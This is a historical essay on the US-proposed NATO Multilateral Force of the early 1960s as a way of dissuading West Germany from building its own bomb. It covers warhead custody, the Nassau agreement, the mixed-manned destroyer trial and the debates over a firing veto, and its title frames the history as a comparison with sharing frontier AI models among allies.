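# The NATO Multilateral Force: shared nuclear weapons as a substitute for a West German bomb, and the comparison with shared frontier AI

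## NATO's nuclear problem and West Germany's position, 1954–1962

The Multilateral Force (MLF) was an American proposal for a fleet of missile-armed ships that several members of NATO, the Western military alliance, would own, pay for and crew together. The United States presented it to its allies in December 1960 and had largely stopped pressing for it by 1965. American officials had several purposes, and a leading one was to keep West Germany from wanting its own bomb, which they hoped a stake in a common force would do. The allies never built the fleet, so the fleet itself cannot explain why West Germany never built a bomb, though the offer of it might. Governments now face a related choice about whether to offer allies a share in a jointly held frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so that those allies do not develop their own.

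### The American guarantee after Sputnik

Extended deterrence is a promise by a nuclear-armed state to use its weapons in defence of an ally. It works only if the adversary believes the promise, and it reassures only if the ally does. In the early 1950s belief came fairly easily. American bombers could reach Soviet cities, and the Soviet Union had little with which to hit back at American ones. NATO had designed its forces, as Kennedy (1961), in *Address before the Canadian Parliament*, put it, in "a period of Western nuclear monopoly". (The phrase is loose, since the Soviet Union first tested a bomb in 1949, but it catches how one-sided the balance was.)

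The Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957. A rocket able to put a satellite into orbit could also, with some further work, carry a warhead to Chicago. An American president who used nuclear weapons to stop a Soviet advance into West Germany would now be risking American cities, and Europeans could reasonably ask whether he would do it. The Wilson Center's *Present at the Undoing*, a study of the MLF based on Dutch cabinet papers, traces the American effort to reassure Europe to this vulnerability. Kustnetsov (2004), in *The Multilateral Force debates*, adds a second source of doubt, the Suez crisis of 1956, which had shown Europeans that the United States would not necessarily support them on matters it considered less than vital.

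American leaders knew about the doubt. In November 1960 Christian Herter, Eisenhower's Secretary of State, told the National Security Council that the basic problem was the allies' fear that the United States would stay out if the Soviets attacked only Europe (State Department, Office of the Historian, *Memorandum of Discussion at the 467th Meeting of the National Security Council*). The remark carries some weight because no allies were present for him to please.

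Eisenhower was meanwhile giving new grounds for the fear. At the same meeting he thought it high time to tell the Europeans to do more, so that some American troops could come home. At the council's next meeting, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 468th Meeting of the National Security Council*, he called keeping five and a half to six divisions in Europe "unproductive". Herter's statement to the allies that December partly reflected this view. In the same statement that offered them a shared missile force, he warned that the American balance-of-payments deficit might make it necessary to redeploy some troops.

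### Who held the warheads

NATO's first response to Sputnik was to move more nuclear weapons closer to the front. Meeting in Paris in December 1957, allied heads of government announced in NATO's *International Situation* that the alliance would stock nuclear warheads for its defence. They also agreed to put intermediate-range missiles at the disposal of the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), the American general who commands NATO's forces there.

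The United States kept custody of the warheads, meaning physical and legal possession, even when an ally owned the missile or the aircraft. John Foster Dulles, Herter's predecessor, explained that by law the nuclear components would remain in American custody, while selected NATO units of various nationalities would train on the weapons without those components, according to a record hosted by ICAAD, a human-rights organisation. In Britain, for instance, Royal Air Force crews operated American Thor missiles, but only Americans could hold the warheads, according to a press report in the files of the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 also kept American officials from sharing responsibility for the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to a history of consultation arrangements held by the same archive.

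On allied airfields, American custody was less clear in practice than in law. The congressional committee that oversaw atomic energy had long worried that this custody was "fictional", and argued that allies in fact had joint possession and control. The National Security Archive holds a summary of its study. An inspector who toured allied bases in April 1962 raised a similar concern in *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962), also held by the Archive. The first potentially significant point he listed was how closely non-American personnel worked with "mated" weapons, meaning aircraft and missiles with the warhead already attached.

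Anyone proposing a shared force therefore had to deal with both allied governments, which suspected that they had too little say over the weapons on their soil, and influential members of Congress, who suspected that the allies had too much. Eisenhower leaned towards sharing. He told the council in November 1960 that the United States should have the right to sell nuclear weapons to allies who needed them, and he complained that withholding submarine-reactor secrets made "second class countries" of them. Thomas Gates, his Secretary of Defense, doubted that Congress would accept NATO control of American submarines, which he thought raised a constitutional issue.

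### What Adenauer renounced in 1954

Chancellor Konrad Adenauer pledged in London on 3 October 1954 that West Germany would undertake "not to manufacture in its territory" any atomic, chemical or biological weapons. The Western powers were then negotiating his country's entry into NATO, and the allies annexed the pledge to a protocol that they signed in Paris on 23 October (*Protocol Modifying and Completing the Brussels Treaty*, 1954, in German History in Documents and Images). Anthony Eden, the British Foreign Secretary, told Parliament that nobody had pressed Adenauer for the pledge and called it "a voluntary act" (Hansard, 1954). Eden had an interest in describing it that way, and even if Adenauer did volunteer the pledge, he did so during negotiations from which his country had a great deal to gain.

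The annex covers only manufacture, and only on West German soil. German History in Documents and Images introduces the document more broadly, as a renunciation of the development, production and use of atomic weapons, and many people have remembered it that way. Adenauer did not promise to refrain from buying or accepting a finished weapon, from owning a missile that carried another country's warhead, or from helping to make weapons abroad, a possibility that the French, Italian and West German governments explored in 1957–58. The annex also exempts equipment and materials used for civilian purposes or for scientific, medical and industrial research, so West Germany could build up a nuclear industry without breaching it.

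Within its narrow scope the promise was firm. The same declaration listed long-range missiles, larger warships and strategic bombers, and for these the allies could lift the ban by a two-thirds vote if SACEUR recommended it and Bonn asked. Atomic weapons had no such exit. Verification was weaker. Adenauer accepted international supervision, yet in 1968 a British minister told the Commons, in Hansard (1968), that the agency responsible did not at that time carry out any controls on atomic weapons. (Euratom, the European atomic energy community, ran separate inspections of civil nuclear material.)

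West Germany could have supplied sailors and some of the money for an MLF ship carrying American-made warheads without breaking its 1954 promise. But that promise alone did not rule out every way West Germany could get a nuclear weapon, so American and European officials kept worrying about a West German bomb.

### Britain, France and the example they set

Britain and France both had their own nuclear weapons by 1962. Britain had first tested a bomb in 1952 and had a force of bombers to carry its warheads. It made the warheads itself but increasingly looked to the United States for the means of delivering them, and it was counting on Skybolt, an American air-launched missile still in development, to extend the bombers' useful life. France tested its first bomb in 1960 and was building a national force, the *force de frappe*. Kustnetsov notes that both governments argued in public that no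 nation could be secure without its own nuclear capability. It was hard to see why this would not also be true of West Germany, which bordered the Soviet bloc, and some analysts on both sides of the Atlantic drew that conclusion after the French test.

### From Herter's concept to Nassau

The MLF grew out of a request by General Lauris Norstad, then SACEUR, for medium-range ballistic missiles in Europe. He suggested a NATO nuclear force armed with mobile, land-based missiles, but an account at the National Security Archive describes his suggestion as vague on structure, composition and control. Robert Bowie, a Harvard professor, reworked the idea in a 1960 report for the State Department. He proposed that the United States first commit Polaris submarines to NATO, and that the allies then create a seaborne missile force that they would jointly finance, own and control. Putting the missiles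 at sea and using mixed manning (crewing each ship with sailors of several nations) would stop any one government from withdrawing its part.

Eisenhower's advisers kept the two stages separate. In the first, Gates explained, the submarines would remain under American control, much like the Sixth Fleet in the Mediterranean, and the United States would give up nothing. Control would change only if the allies agreed to acquire about 100 missiles of their own for the joint force. Douglas Dillon, Herter's deputy, sounded out three capitals and reported that the Germans welcomed the plan as it stood, the French welcomed it with reservations, and the British objected to part of it and hoped not to see any details. Some French officials thought the plan would give President de Gaulle a way out of his commitment to a national force, but he did not take it. This is early but weak evidence on whether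 a share in a joint force can replace a national programme, because Dillon was passing on the impressions of unnamed officials and France had already tested a bomb. On Dillon's advice, the council decided to offer NATO a concept and hold back the detailed paper.

Herter presented the proposal in Paris on 16 December 1960. The Office of the Historian's *Airgram From the Delegation at the North Atlantic Council Ministerial Meeting* (1960) records his statement, which proposed a force with multilateral ownership, financing and control, and with mixed manning as far as SACEUR found it workable. The United States would commit five Polaris submarines before the end of 1963 under existing procedures, and warheads for the force would remain in American custody. On how to decide on use, Herter said only that the allies would have to develop "a suitable formula". He added that American participation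 would need action by Congress. Without naming West Germany, he argued for a common force on the grounds that further national nuclear forces would divide the alliance, duplicate effort and encourage competition.

The eleven foreign ministers who spoke after Herter all welcomed the proposals. According to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Delegation at the North Atlantic Council Ministerial Meeting*, most were particularly pleased with the five submarines and the American pledge to keep its warheads available to NATO, and all stressed the complexity of the multilateral part. So the allies were most enthusiastic about the items that did not change who controlled the weapons. In their communiqué (NATO, 1960), the ministers took note of the multilateral suggestion "with great interest" and referred it for study. The British government told the House of Lords that Herter had not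 asked for immediate decisions (Hansard, 1960).

John F. Kennedy took office a month later and kept the idea alive without committing himself to it. Speaking in Ottawa on 17 May 1961, he repeated the commitment of five Polaris submarines and promised that more would follow. He then looked to "the possibility of eventually establishing" a seaborne NATO force, truly multilateral in ownership and control, if the allies wanted it and found it feasible, and once NATO had met its goals for non-nuclear forces. Historians usually treat this speech as his endorsement of the MLF, but the endorsement was heavily conditional. Eisenhower's council had considered a similar requirement for better conventional forces, and John Irwin, a Defense Department official, had warned that it would ensure the plan's defeat before anyone presented it.

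NATO also tried the more modest step of giving members a say in planning the use of nuclear weapons without sharing ownership of them. Under the Athens Guidelines of 1962, the United States promised to consult the alliance before using nuclear weapons, if time allowed.

The multilateral proposal was two years old and still under discussion when Kennedy met Harold Macmillan, the British Prime Minister, at Nassau in the Bahamas on 18–21 December 1962. The meeting gave it its first serious push. Kennedy recalled in a statement the following year that a joint State and Defense Department mission had toured Europe in autumn 1962 to discuss the idea. According to the White House's *Last conversation with the President before NATO meeting of December 1962* (1962), the Secretaries of State and Defense brought him three questions for last-minute review on 10 December: Skybolt, the Azores and "the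 multilateral deterrent".

The commitment to a multilateral force was a by-product of a missile sale. Kennedy had decided to cancel the Skybolt missile, which left Britain without a future means of delivering its nuclear weapons, and he agreed to supply Polaris missiles, to be fitted with British warheads, for British submarines. In the *Joint Statement Following Discussions With Prime Minister Macmillan*, published by the American Presidency Project, the two leaders agreed that the purpose of the sale must be "the development of a multilateral NATO nuclear force", in close consultation with the other allies, and promised their "best endeavors to this end". Britain would make its Polaris submarines available for inclusion in the force, and the United States would contribute at least equal forces. Macmillan reserved the right to use the British submarines independently if his government decided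 that "supreme national interests" were at stake. To begin immediately, the two countries could assign some existing bombers and other nuclear forces to NATO.

The text commits them to nothing more. It does not mention mixed crews, joint ownership, a date, a budget or West Germany. The word "multilateral" could cover a fleet of the kind Herter had described, or forces that took their targets from NATO but remained national. British readers noticed the vagueness at once. Time's *The Allies After Nassau* reported that Conservative members of Parliament were worried about the "small type" and were asking whether Britain would end up with no strike force of its own. Hansard's *NATO Nuclear Force* records that a member asked Macmillan whether other participating countries would have the same right of withdrawal as Britain. He replied that the statement had not specified their terms and that those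 countries would have to discuss them with the NATO Council.

For West Germany, those terms were the central issue. Britain was to have its own submarines and warheads, and could withdraw them. A country with no warheads could expect only what Herter had outlined, a part in a force whose warheads the United States kept. That force would probably be subject to an owner's veto, the right of the state that supplies a shared capability to forbid its use. If the West German government feared, as Herter said the allies did, that a president would not fire American missiles to defend Hamburg, it would see that he could also refuse to release the fleet's. If it chiefly wanted standing alongside Britain and France, it might have minded the veto less. The arguments for and against the MLF divide on whether a share under another state's veto can replace a national programme.

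## The proposed fleet: ships, crews, money and the firing rule

The Nassau statement committed the United States to a multilateral force but did not describe it. American officials had to work out the details within about two months, because Kennedy was sending Livingston Merchant, a diplomat he had called out of retirement, to explain the force in allied capitals. United Press International (UPI) reported its main features on 4 March 1963. According to *Details Of Nuclear Force Proposals* (1963), the version of the UPI story published in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, the force would carry about 200 Polaris missiles on 25 or more surface vessels, probably redesigned cargo ships, with eight missiles or fewer on each.

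### Twenty-five ships, 200 missiles

Later accounts usually give 25 ships with eight missiles each, and documents of the time support this. Merchant spoke of 25 surface ships when he briefed Kennedy in February 1963. *Destroyer with a mixed Crew* (1964), in Stars and Stripes, the newspaper for American forces, gives exactly these figures. UPI's "25 or more" suggests that the number of ships was not quite settled at the start.

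Officials on both sides called the missiles medium-range. The newest version, the Polaris A-3, which the US Navy first took to sea in 1964, could fly about 2,500 nautical miles, so a ship in the Mediterranean could have reached Moscow, though UPI named no targets. Chancellor Adenauer worried that missiles at sea might take the place of weapons on land. When George Ball, the American Under Secretary of State, visited Bonn in January 1963, Adenauer pointed to 22 Soviet divisions on the eastern frontier and asked whether a seaborne force might call NATO's forward strategy into question. Ball replied that the fleet would add to the nuclear forces in Europe and replace none of them, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Germany to the Department of State*.

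Either NATO or a consortium of the paying members would own the MLF's ships and missiles, so no single government could take back a ship. UPI reported that the sailors would give up their national identities and join a NATO legion with its own uniform and flag. In the other force planned after Nassau, the NATO Nuclear Force, the crews would remain national. Britain would assign its bombers to it and the United States three Polaris submarines, and both governments would have the right of withdrawal that Macmillan had reserved at Nassau.

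### Why ships replaced submarines

Washington still leaned towards submarines in January 1963. Ball told Adenauer that submarines were militarily more secure, while surface ships were cheaper and avoided some of the difficulties of mixing crews. An American paper from February 1963, held by the National Security Archive, listed points for officials to make to the Italians, including that the choice between them remained open.

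Merchant had settled on ships by the time he left for Paris on 22 February. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records the reasons he gave Kennedy at a White House meeting that month. He cited cost, availability and training, and said that foreign yards could build the ships, whereas the submarines had to be built in the United States. At a second meeting he added that ships would be easier to manage and ready sooner.

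Some officials also feared that allied sailors on a nuclear submarine would learn how its reactor worked. John McCone, the director of the CIA, doubted that the danger was significant, and Kennedy asked him and Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, to review the matter. Kennedy also made a point in favour of surface ships, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*. He remarked that the pursuit of the Venezuelan freighter *Anzoátegui*, which hijackers had just seized, showed how hard it would be to track a fleet of surface missile ships.

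Kustnetsov recounts that the West Germans were sceptical about surface ships but that Adenauer accepted them in a letter to Kennedy at the end of April 1963. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Germany* quotes what appears to be that letter, in which Adenauer's acceptance is conditional. He wrote that his government would do all it could to win over parliament and the public if expert discussions showed that ships were the best carriers.

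### What it would cost, and who would pay

Merchant told Kennedy that he lacked precise figures, but he roughly estimated $1.8 billion for a force of eight submarines and "a little more" for 25 surface ships. The surface fleet would have carried 200 missiles and the submarines 128, at sixteen each. By this estimate, the surface fleet would have cost a little over $9 million per missile and the submarine force about $14 million.

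Time reported in 1963 that the surface fleet would cost $500 million a year, which comes to $5 billion over ten years. Merchant's much smaller figure probably covered building the force but not running it for ten years, though this is not clear from the record of his briefing.

The division of the costs was never as settled as the total. UPI reported that the United States expected the Europeans to pay more than half of both the initial and the continuing costs. Time reported that Merchant had obtained a commitment from West Germany to pay 40 per cent, which the magazine put at $200 million a year. Kustnetsov adds that Britain was willing to pay 10 per cent. Greece and Turkey would take part only if the United States helped them financially, and Belgium did not want to raise its defence budget. West Germany was therefore by far the largest prospective European contributor, and the plan depended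 heavily on its money. But "commitment" is Time's word, and the Bundestag would still have had to approve any West German share.

### Mixed manning

Mixed manning was the physical safeguard against a government ignoring the rules. To seize a ship, one nation's sailors would have had to overpower the rest of the crew and then run the engines, navigation and missiles by themselves.

How well this works depends on how the posts are divided. On the trial ship described below, no nation was to provide more than 40 per cent of any department, according to The Big Nickel's *Mixed Manning Demonstration Was a Success*, an article on the website of the ship's veterans. Each department therefore needed at least three nationalities, since two nations at the limit would fill only 80 per cent of its posts. If the cap had applied only to the crew as a whole, a country with a modest share of the crew could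 have filled every post in the missile department.

Mixed manning would have made an unauthorised launch harder, but it would also have made an authorised one depend on sailors whose governments might have changed their minds. A national contingent too small to fire a ship's missiles may still be large enough to stop the rest of the crew from firing them.

### The trial on USS *Claude V. Ricketts*

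Kennedy asked for a study of an experimental mixed-manned ship in the Sixth Fleet, to test whether such a crew could work and to show that the United States was still interested in the idea. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, passed on the request in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 253* (Bundy, 1963). Ball supported the experiment but thought it would look better if the Germans or the Italians proposed it.

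Rusk reported in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Johnson* that by January 1964 the West Germans, Greeks, Turks, Italians and British had agreed to take part in the trial and the Belgians had declined. The White House approved the trial on 20 January. The Dutch cabinet agreed in February to send 20 to 25 men, according to the Wilson Center.

The Navy chose the guided-missile destroyer USS *Biddle*, and the first foreign officer, a Briton, came aboard in June 1964. In July the Navy renamed the ship *Claude V. Ricketts*, after an admiral who had done much of the work on mixed manning. Stars and Stripes reported the full crew that November. The American enlisted figure below comes from The Big Nickel.

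| Nation | Officers | Enlisted men |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 10 | 164 |
| West Germany | 2 | 47 |
| Italy | 2 | 30 |
| Britain | 2 | 24 |
| Greece | 2 | 24 |
| Netherlands | 1 | 17 |
| Turkey | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 20 | 316 |

The caption of a Wikimedia Commons photograph, *NATO sailors on USS Claude V. Ricketts (DDG-5) in 1965* (2014), gives 40 West German enlisted men instead of 47. The higher number is probably right, because the contingents add up to 316 only with 47, and Kustnetsov also gives 316. However, he mistakes the whole crew of 20 officers and 316 men for its foreign half, which was 10 officers and 152 men.

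Many accounts give another figure, 24 officers and 330 enlisted men. This must also be a total for the ship, since it matches the standard complement of a destroyer of this class and exceeds the trial crew by four officers and 14 men.

The trial mostly tested how well the men could live and work together. Stars and Stripes listed the issues as differences in pay, customs, food and religion. Every foreign sailor had to speak English before joining. The Navy berthed men by working division rather than nationality, so some compartments held men from seven nations. Each navy set its own men's pay, in dollars, and the captain handled discipline with the senior officer of the offender's country. On a typical watch an Italian officer had charge of the bridge, with a Dutch deputy, a German at the helm and a British boatswain's mate.

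The destroyer left for the Mediterranean in February 1965 and came home in July. Its captain, Commander Thomas Fortson, said on his return that he was even more convinced that mixed manning was militarily feasible, according to The Press' *Mixed-Manning "Feasible"* (1965). The Turkish sailors had apparently left by then, since the newspaper listed only six nations and The Big Nickel describes the Turkish part in the crew as brief. When the trial ended in December, Paul Nitze, the Secretary of the Navy, said its objective had been "singularly achieved".

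Fortson was judging his own ship and Nitze his own navy, so both had a stake in the project, which two presidents had backed. Priest (2005), in *'In Common Cause'*, had no such stake and also calls the demonstration a considerable success, but he finds that manning a ship this way has inherent long-term disadvantages.

The *Ricketts* succeeded as a test of seamanship, but its crew never had to decide whether to carry out an order from a committee of governments. The ship carried anti-aircraft and anti-submarine missiles but no Polaris, and it remained an American warship with an American captain and second-in-command. Americans made up 52 per cent of the crew, so the 40 per cent cap cannot have held in every department.

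### Who could give the order to fire

The allies never agreed on a firing procedure, but American papers from 1963 outline one. The request would presumably have come from a member government or from SACEUR, under whose command both Ball and Adenauer wanted to place the force. It would then have gone to a committee of the participating governments, where Kennedy's instructions to Merchant called for unanimous consent. The United States would have exercised its veto through the vote its member cast on the President's behalf.

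Under existing law, the American custodians on each ship could also have refused to release the warheads. Merchant's team wanted to remove this second safeguard. John McNaughton, a Defense Department official, told Kennedy that the fleet would be easier to sell if the United States exercised control "at the summit", like the other participants, and not all the way down the line as the sole holder of the warheads. That meant changing the custody law, and Bundy noted that neither he nor Kennedy had understood this before. Kennedy at first wanted to avoid any change, then appeared to accept one after his advisers argued that Congress might agree as long as the unanimity rule stayed.

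Once every government agreed, the order to fire would have gone out to the ships. Kennedy had once assured Adenauer that if the President could not be reached, someone else would always be available to order the use of American weapons, and Adenauer hoped for a similar arrangement for the fleet. Ball suggested an executive committee that could act without delay under guidance agreed beforehand. He did not explain how this would fit with each government's veto, and each added government was one more to reach while Soviet missiles were in the air.

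### Unanimity, majority vote and the European clause

Unanimity had the advantage of appearing to treat all members equally. Merchant described it to Kennedy as a "reciprocal relinquishment of the veto by all", although the rule gave every member a veto. The West Germans disliked it because, according to Kustnetsov, they worried that other European countries could block the use of nuclear weapons on German territory. A majority vote with an American veto would have met that objection, since Bonn would have needed the agreement of Washington and enough other members to form a majority, but not all of them.

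The European clause was a proposed promise that the United States would reconsider its veto if Western Europe united politically. It appealed to people who saw the fleet as a step towards a European force, and Bonn had argued early on that a political union including Britain should control the weapons. Bundy thought that in ten years the Europeans would hardly be willing to leave everything in American hands. But Kennedy thought giving up the veto would mean acknowledging that European interests differed from American ones, which he was not prepared to do. He approved Merchant's instructions only after revising the passage on control so that it did not imply greater flexibility later. This change seems to have kept anything like the European clause out of the opening offer.

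Kennedy would have accepted less than a fleet. At the first February meeting he outlined an arrangement based on existing American and British forces, with an executive committee that had access to Omaha, the headquarters of the American strategic bomber and missile command. This would have given the allies a say, but no ships, without reducing American control.

### A 40 per cent owner against an American refusal

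Suppose the fleet's members are the seven nations of the *Ricketts* trial, and Bonn pays 40 per cent of the cost. Soviet forces cross into West Germany, and Bonn wants the fleet to fire, but the President refuses.

Under a unanimity rule, West Germany could not fire the fleet without American consent, even if it persuaded all five other allies. Its 40 per cent share would not give it a larger vote than Turkey, which would have a far smaller stake. West Germany could also stop the United States from firing the fleet's 200 missiles. But the President could still use American missiles outside the fleet, so this veto would not protect West Germany from a nuclear war it wanted to avoid.

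Under a majority vote with an American veto, the fleet still could not fire without Washington's consent. Bonn would gain only when Washington agreed with it and a smaller ally objected. In exchange, it would lose its own veto, so the others could outvote it and launch. Even if votes were weighted by financial contribution, West Germany's 40 per cent and Britain's 10 per cent would make exactly half, so the two would need a third partner for a majority, and the American veto would still stand.

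The European clause promised only that the United States would reconsider its veto if Western Europe united. Until then, the firing rule would stay the same. If Western Europe did unite and the United States chose to give up its veto, a European authority could order a launch over American objections. West Germany would have one voice in that authority and would have to persuade France, Italy and perhaps Britain.

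Seizing a ship would not have worked either, since German sailors could never fill more than 40 per cent of the posts that a launch required. Under any of these rules, a 40 per cent owner acting alone could at most prevent a launch. Adenauer's letter to Kennedy suggests that he understood and accepted this. He recognised that using the fleet would most probably require help from American strategic forces anyway, so a launch against American wishes made little military sense.

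### The fleet beside the American arsenal

The fleet's 200 missiles would have filled twelve and a half Polaris submarines. The US Navy was building 41 of these submarines, with 656 missiles, and the Air Force had bombers and land-based missiles. Kustnetsov puts the American share of all NATO's nuclear weapons at 95 per cent even with the fleet in service. Time wrote that the surface force would be of little strategic value. The Dutch defence minister, Piet de Jong, called it "inefficient, superfluous, and therefore undesirable", and his ministry argued in a paper that the Western allies already had more than enough nuclear weapons. De Jong was also protecting his budget for conventional forces, but American officials hardly disputed the military point, and Kennedy saw no urgent military need for the fleet.

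The MLF would have carried more than three times as many missiles as the 64 Polaris that Britain eventually put to sea. West Germany, which had no nuclear weapons, would have been the force's largest European shareholder, though it could never have fired a missile on its own. The fleet's supporters had to argue that Bonn wanted this kind of standing.

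## The case for: a shared fleet would remove the reason for a German bomb

The MLF's firmest supporters worked in the State Department. Ball drafted many of the papers on it and directed a special working group, according to the State Department's *Selection and Editorial Policies*, an editorial note to its published records. Merchant also supported it, as did Walt Rostow, who ran the department's policy planning, and two other officials, Robert Schaetzel and Henry Owen. They were building on Bowie's 1960 report, to which Owen had contributed. Their argument depended on a forecast of what West Germany would do if its allies kept refusing it a part in nuclear forces. Kennedy and Johnson also used this argument, with reservations.

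### A rich ally in second place

By the early 1960s West Germany was rich again, exposed to a Soviet advance and building up a large army for NATO. Britain and France, the European allies it most naturally compared itself with, had nuclear weapons, which West Germany had promised not to make. Supporters of the shared fleet thought German politicians could not defend this arrangement to their voters forever.

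Merchant told Kennedy in February 1963 that the Germans would pay a lot of money for "first-class citizenship", and said the American ambassador in Bonn agreed. According to the State Department's record of the meeting, Rostow argued that control of the weapons was not an urgent question for the Germans, because they distrusted the British, the French and the Italians and mainly wanted an arrangement that would keep the United States tied to them. Kennedy asked why they were looking for something new if they trusted the Americans so much. Rostow replied that they merely wanted first-class citizenship, and that a part in a nuclear force was a symbol of it.

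This exchange explains how supporters could believe that Bonn would value a share in weapons it could not fire on its own. If West Germany wanted status, an American veto would not necessarily have spoiled the offer, as long as the other European members lived under the same rules. But Rostow was describing German feelings from Washington, to a president who had just suggested that the Germans might lose interest once they saw how little they were getting for their money. Merchant said he was not optimistic about the project but thought it worth a serious try.

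### Where a refusal would lead

Supporters did not think West Germany would simply stay as it was if the allies turned it down. Rusk told the same meeting that the alternative to a multilateral force seemed to be national deterrents and proliferation, and that the United States could expect France and West Germany to work more closely together if it held back. The two countries had signed a treaty of friendship that January. In June he told Joseph Luns, the Dutch foreign minister, that he believed the treaty included a secret nuclear clause. According to the Wilson Center, Luns did not believe it at all and tried to calm Kennedy's fears of French help for a German force by pointing to Bonn's loyalty to America.

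Kennedy set out the supporters' forecast most fully in a letter to Macmillan dated 28 May 1963, which the State Department (1963) cabled to its embassy in London. He wanted Britain to join the negotiations on the fleet, but the British were reluctant, partly because of the cost and partly because of doubts about the German role. Kennedy called the Germans "the heart of the problem" and wrote that the MLF was "the only safe one" of the available ways of dealing with them.

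If it failed, he expected the Germans in the short run to press hard for a new bilateral arrangement with the United States, probably with land-based strategic missiles in West Germany. He thought this would appeal to the British and American governments only by comparison with a Franco-German or purely German effort. In the long run, he thought the Germans might move towards a partly clandestine arrangement with France and, if that did not work, towards an independent nuclear effort, "not now but in time".

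Kennedy gave two reasons for expecting this. He wrote that experience after both world wars showed the Germans would not accept a "permanently and passively subordinate status" in arms. He did not elaborate, but the victors of 1918 had limited Germany's forces by treaty, and Germany had evaded the limits and then repudiated them. His second reason was that Adenauer, who was 87 and due to retire that autumn, had kept his country non-nuclear partly by personal choice. A successor would face pressure from men such as Franz Josef Strauss, the former defence minister, and Kennedy thought restraint would then be impossible. He sent Macmillan a recent newspaper interview with Kai-Uwe von Hassel, Strauss's successor, as evidence that German politicians would struggle to defend restraint without a partnership in the MLF.

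The letter is good evidence of the argument but weaker evidence of how firmly Kennedy believed it. He was writing to persuade, and he understood that the British cabinet would consider the matter that week. Three months earlier he had asked his advisers whether they could do something for the Germans without giving up American control, and had warned them not to stick with the MLF too long if it looked like a losing proposition. He may have changed his mind by the time he wrote the letter, or left his doubts out of it. His forecast also gave no date, so a decade without a West German move towards a bomb would not have disproved it.

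### What the share would give Bonn

John Leddy, a State Department official, recalled in the LBJ Presidential Library's *Oral History Transcript* (1969) that McNamara at one time favoured the fleet because it could satisfy West Germany's wish to belong to a nuclear grouping without letting it have a national weapon. Leddy also recalled that the Navy was interested because the fleet would make the Navy bigger, so not everyone who backed the MLF did so because of Germany.

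The fleet would have made West Germany the equal of the other European members, though nobody proposed making it the equal of the United States. According to the State Department's record of talks with British ministers in December 1964, Ball said this equality was the reason for mixed manning. A German officer on a mixed-manned ship would have the same standing as an Italian or British one, whereas with separate national forces the British would have submarines and the Germans would not. Ball argued that Britain therefore had to put its own sailors in the mixed crews, because if it only contributed submarines with British crews, it would be staying out of something that everyone else had joined. The British ministers replied that equality depended on control and that it did not matter who crewed the ships.

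Supporters thought the fleet would make Europe more secure by binding the United States to it. Von Hassel had told McNamara that his government feared American isolationism and expected the MLF to keep the Americans committed for a long time. He had some reason to worry, since Eisenhower had wanted to bring troops home only a few years before. A later president could withdraw an army division by his own decision, but to leave the MLF he would presumably have had to break a treaty and take American sailors off jointly owned ships.

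The force would also have tied West Germany to the United States. Merchant told Kennedy that a successful force would have "extricated the Germans from the exclusive French embrace". Bonn would have spent money on ships it could not withdraw, and that money would not have been available for a weapons programme with France. The United States would also have gained financially. Kennedy told Macmillan that the fleet would allow substantial savings on American strategic forces aimed at the same targets, and McNamara told von Hassel that the Germans would be paying for something Americans had financed until then.

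### Making national forces look obsolete

A fleet that satisfied only West Germany would have left the British and French forces as an example for it to follow. Supporters hoped the fleet would gradually absorb those forces. In *The North Atlantic Nations* (1960), Bowie argued that Britain's experience showed no major European power could produce a credible deterrent from its own resources. In a 1991 foreword, he recalled assuming that the fleet would appeal to the West Germans, Italians, Belgians and Dutch, and that skilful diplomacy could probably bring in Britain's national force and perhaps, once de Gaulle had gone, even France's.

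Ball gave Adenauer much the same picture in January 1963. According to the State Department's account of their meeting, Ball hoped to turn the existing national forces into a multilateral one in the long run, and said that a force created quickly would set an example and attract them. When Bowie first briefed Eisenhower, the president had thought the whole idea of NATO would fall apart if the Europeans would not accept collective forces in place of national ones, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*.

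This was the least convincing part of the case by the time Ball made it. A month earlier, at Nassau, Kennedy had agreed to keep Britain's national force going and to let Britain withdraw it, and he had made France a similar offer. When Adenauer asked about the right of withdrawal, Ball replied that Macmillan saw little chance of ever using the force independently but had to deal with British memories of standing alone in 1940. If those memories could justify a British national force, a German politician could find reasons for a German one. Bowie later blamed the MLF's confused course partly on the Nassau agreement.

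### European unity and the American veto

Many supporters also hoped the fleet would help unite Western Europe, which Bowie listed among his original purposes. He thought the prospect of the MLF one day becoming a European force would encourage integration, and that a European Community with Britain in it could become a full and equal partner of the United States. Eisenhower liked the idea that the force might eventually become a European deterrent.

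Jean Monnet, one of the founders of the European Community, told Luns in late 1964 that nuclear cooperation between West Germany, France and Britain, in the MLF or something like it, was the only alternative to an independent German force. Ludwig Erhard, Adenauer's successor as chancellor, and Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister, considered presenting the MLF and European political cooperation as a package. Monnet and Luns thought this unwise because it would give de Gaulle an easy excuse to veto both.

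The two aims conflicted over the American veto. A permanent veto made the MLF a strong barrier to proliferation but a less attractive offer. Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador in Paris, thought the idea would collapse unless the United States gave way on control. If the United States might one day give up its veto, Europeans who wanted a deterrent of their own had much more reason to join and pay. But then West Germany might eventually share control of nuclear weapons whose use the United States could not block.

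Bowie's report favored the stronger offer, a "veto-free" NATO force. SACEUR would have advance authority to fire it in response to a large-scale nuclear attack, and the allies' council would decide on its use in other circumstances. The Europeans could then feel that they were deterring the Soviet Union "by means under their own control", though SACEUR was an American general, which would have reassured Washington more than Paris. Mixed crews would stop any of the allies from acquiring a national arsenal, so Bowie could argue that giving up the American veto would not help West Germany get its own bomb. He was less sure about secrets, and wanted the United States to keep the design of the warheads secure only "if feasible".

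Washington's position was more cautious by December 1964. Ball told the British that the Americans would consider giving up the veto only if Europe united under a single executive. Denis Healey, the British Defence Secretary, answered that even this formula could mean the end of non-proliferation, because it would give nuclear weapons to countries that did not have them. Rusk could not see the problem, since he could not imagine a united Europe without France or Britain in it. He presumably meant that such a Europe would replace an existing nuclear power, so the number of nuclear powers would not rise. That answers Healey if proliferation means more independent arsenals, but it does not address the worry, shared by many of West Germany's neighbours, that Germans would have a say over a weapon with no American check.

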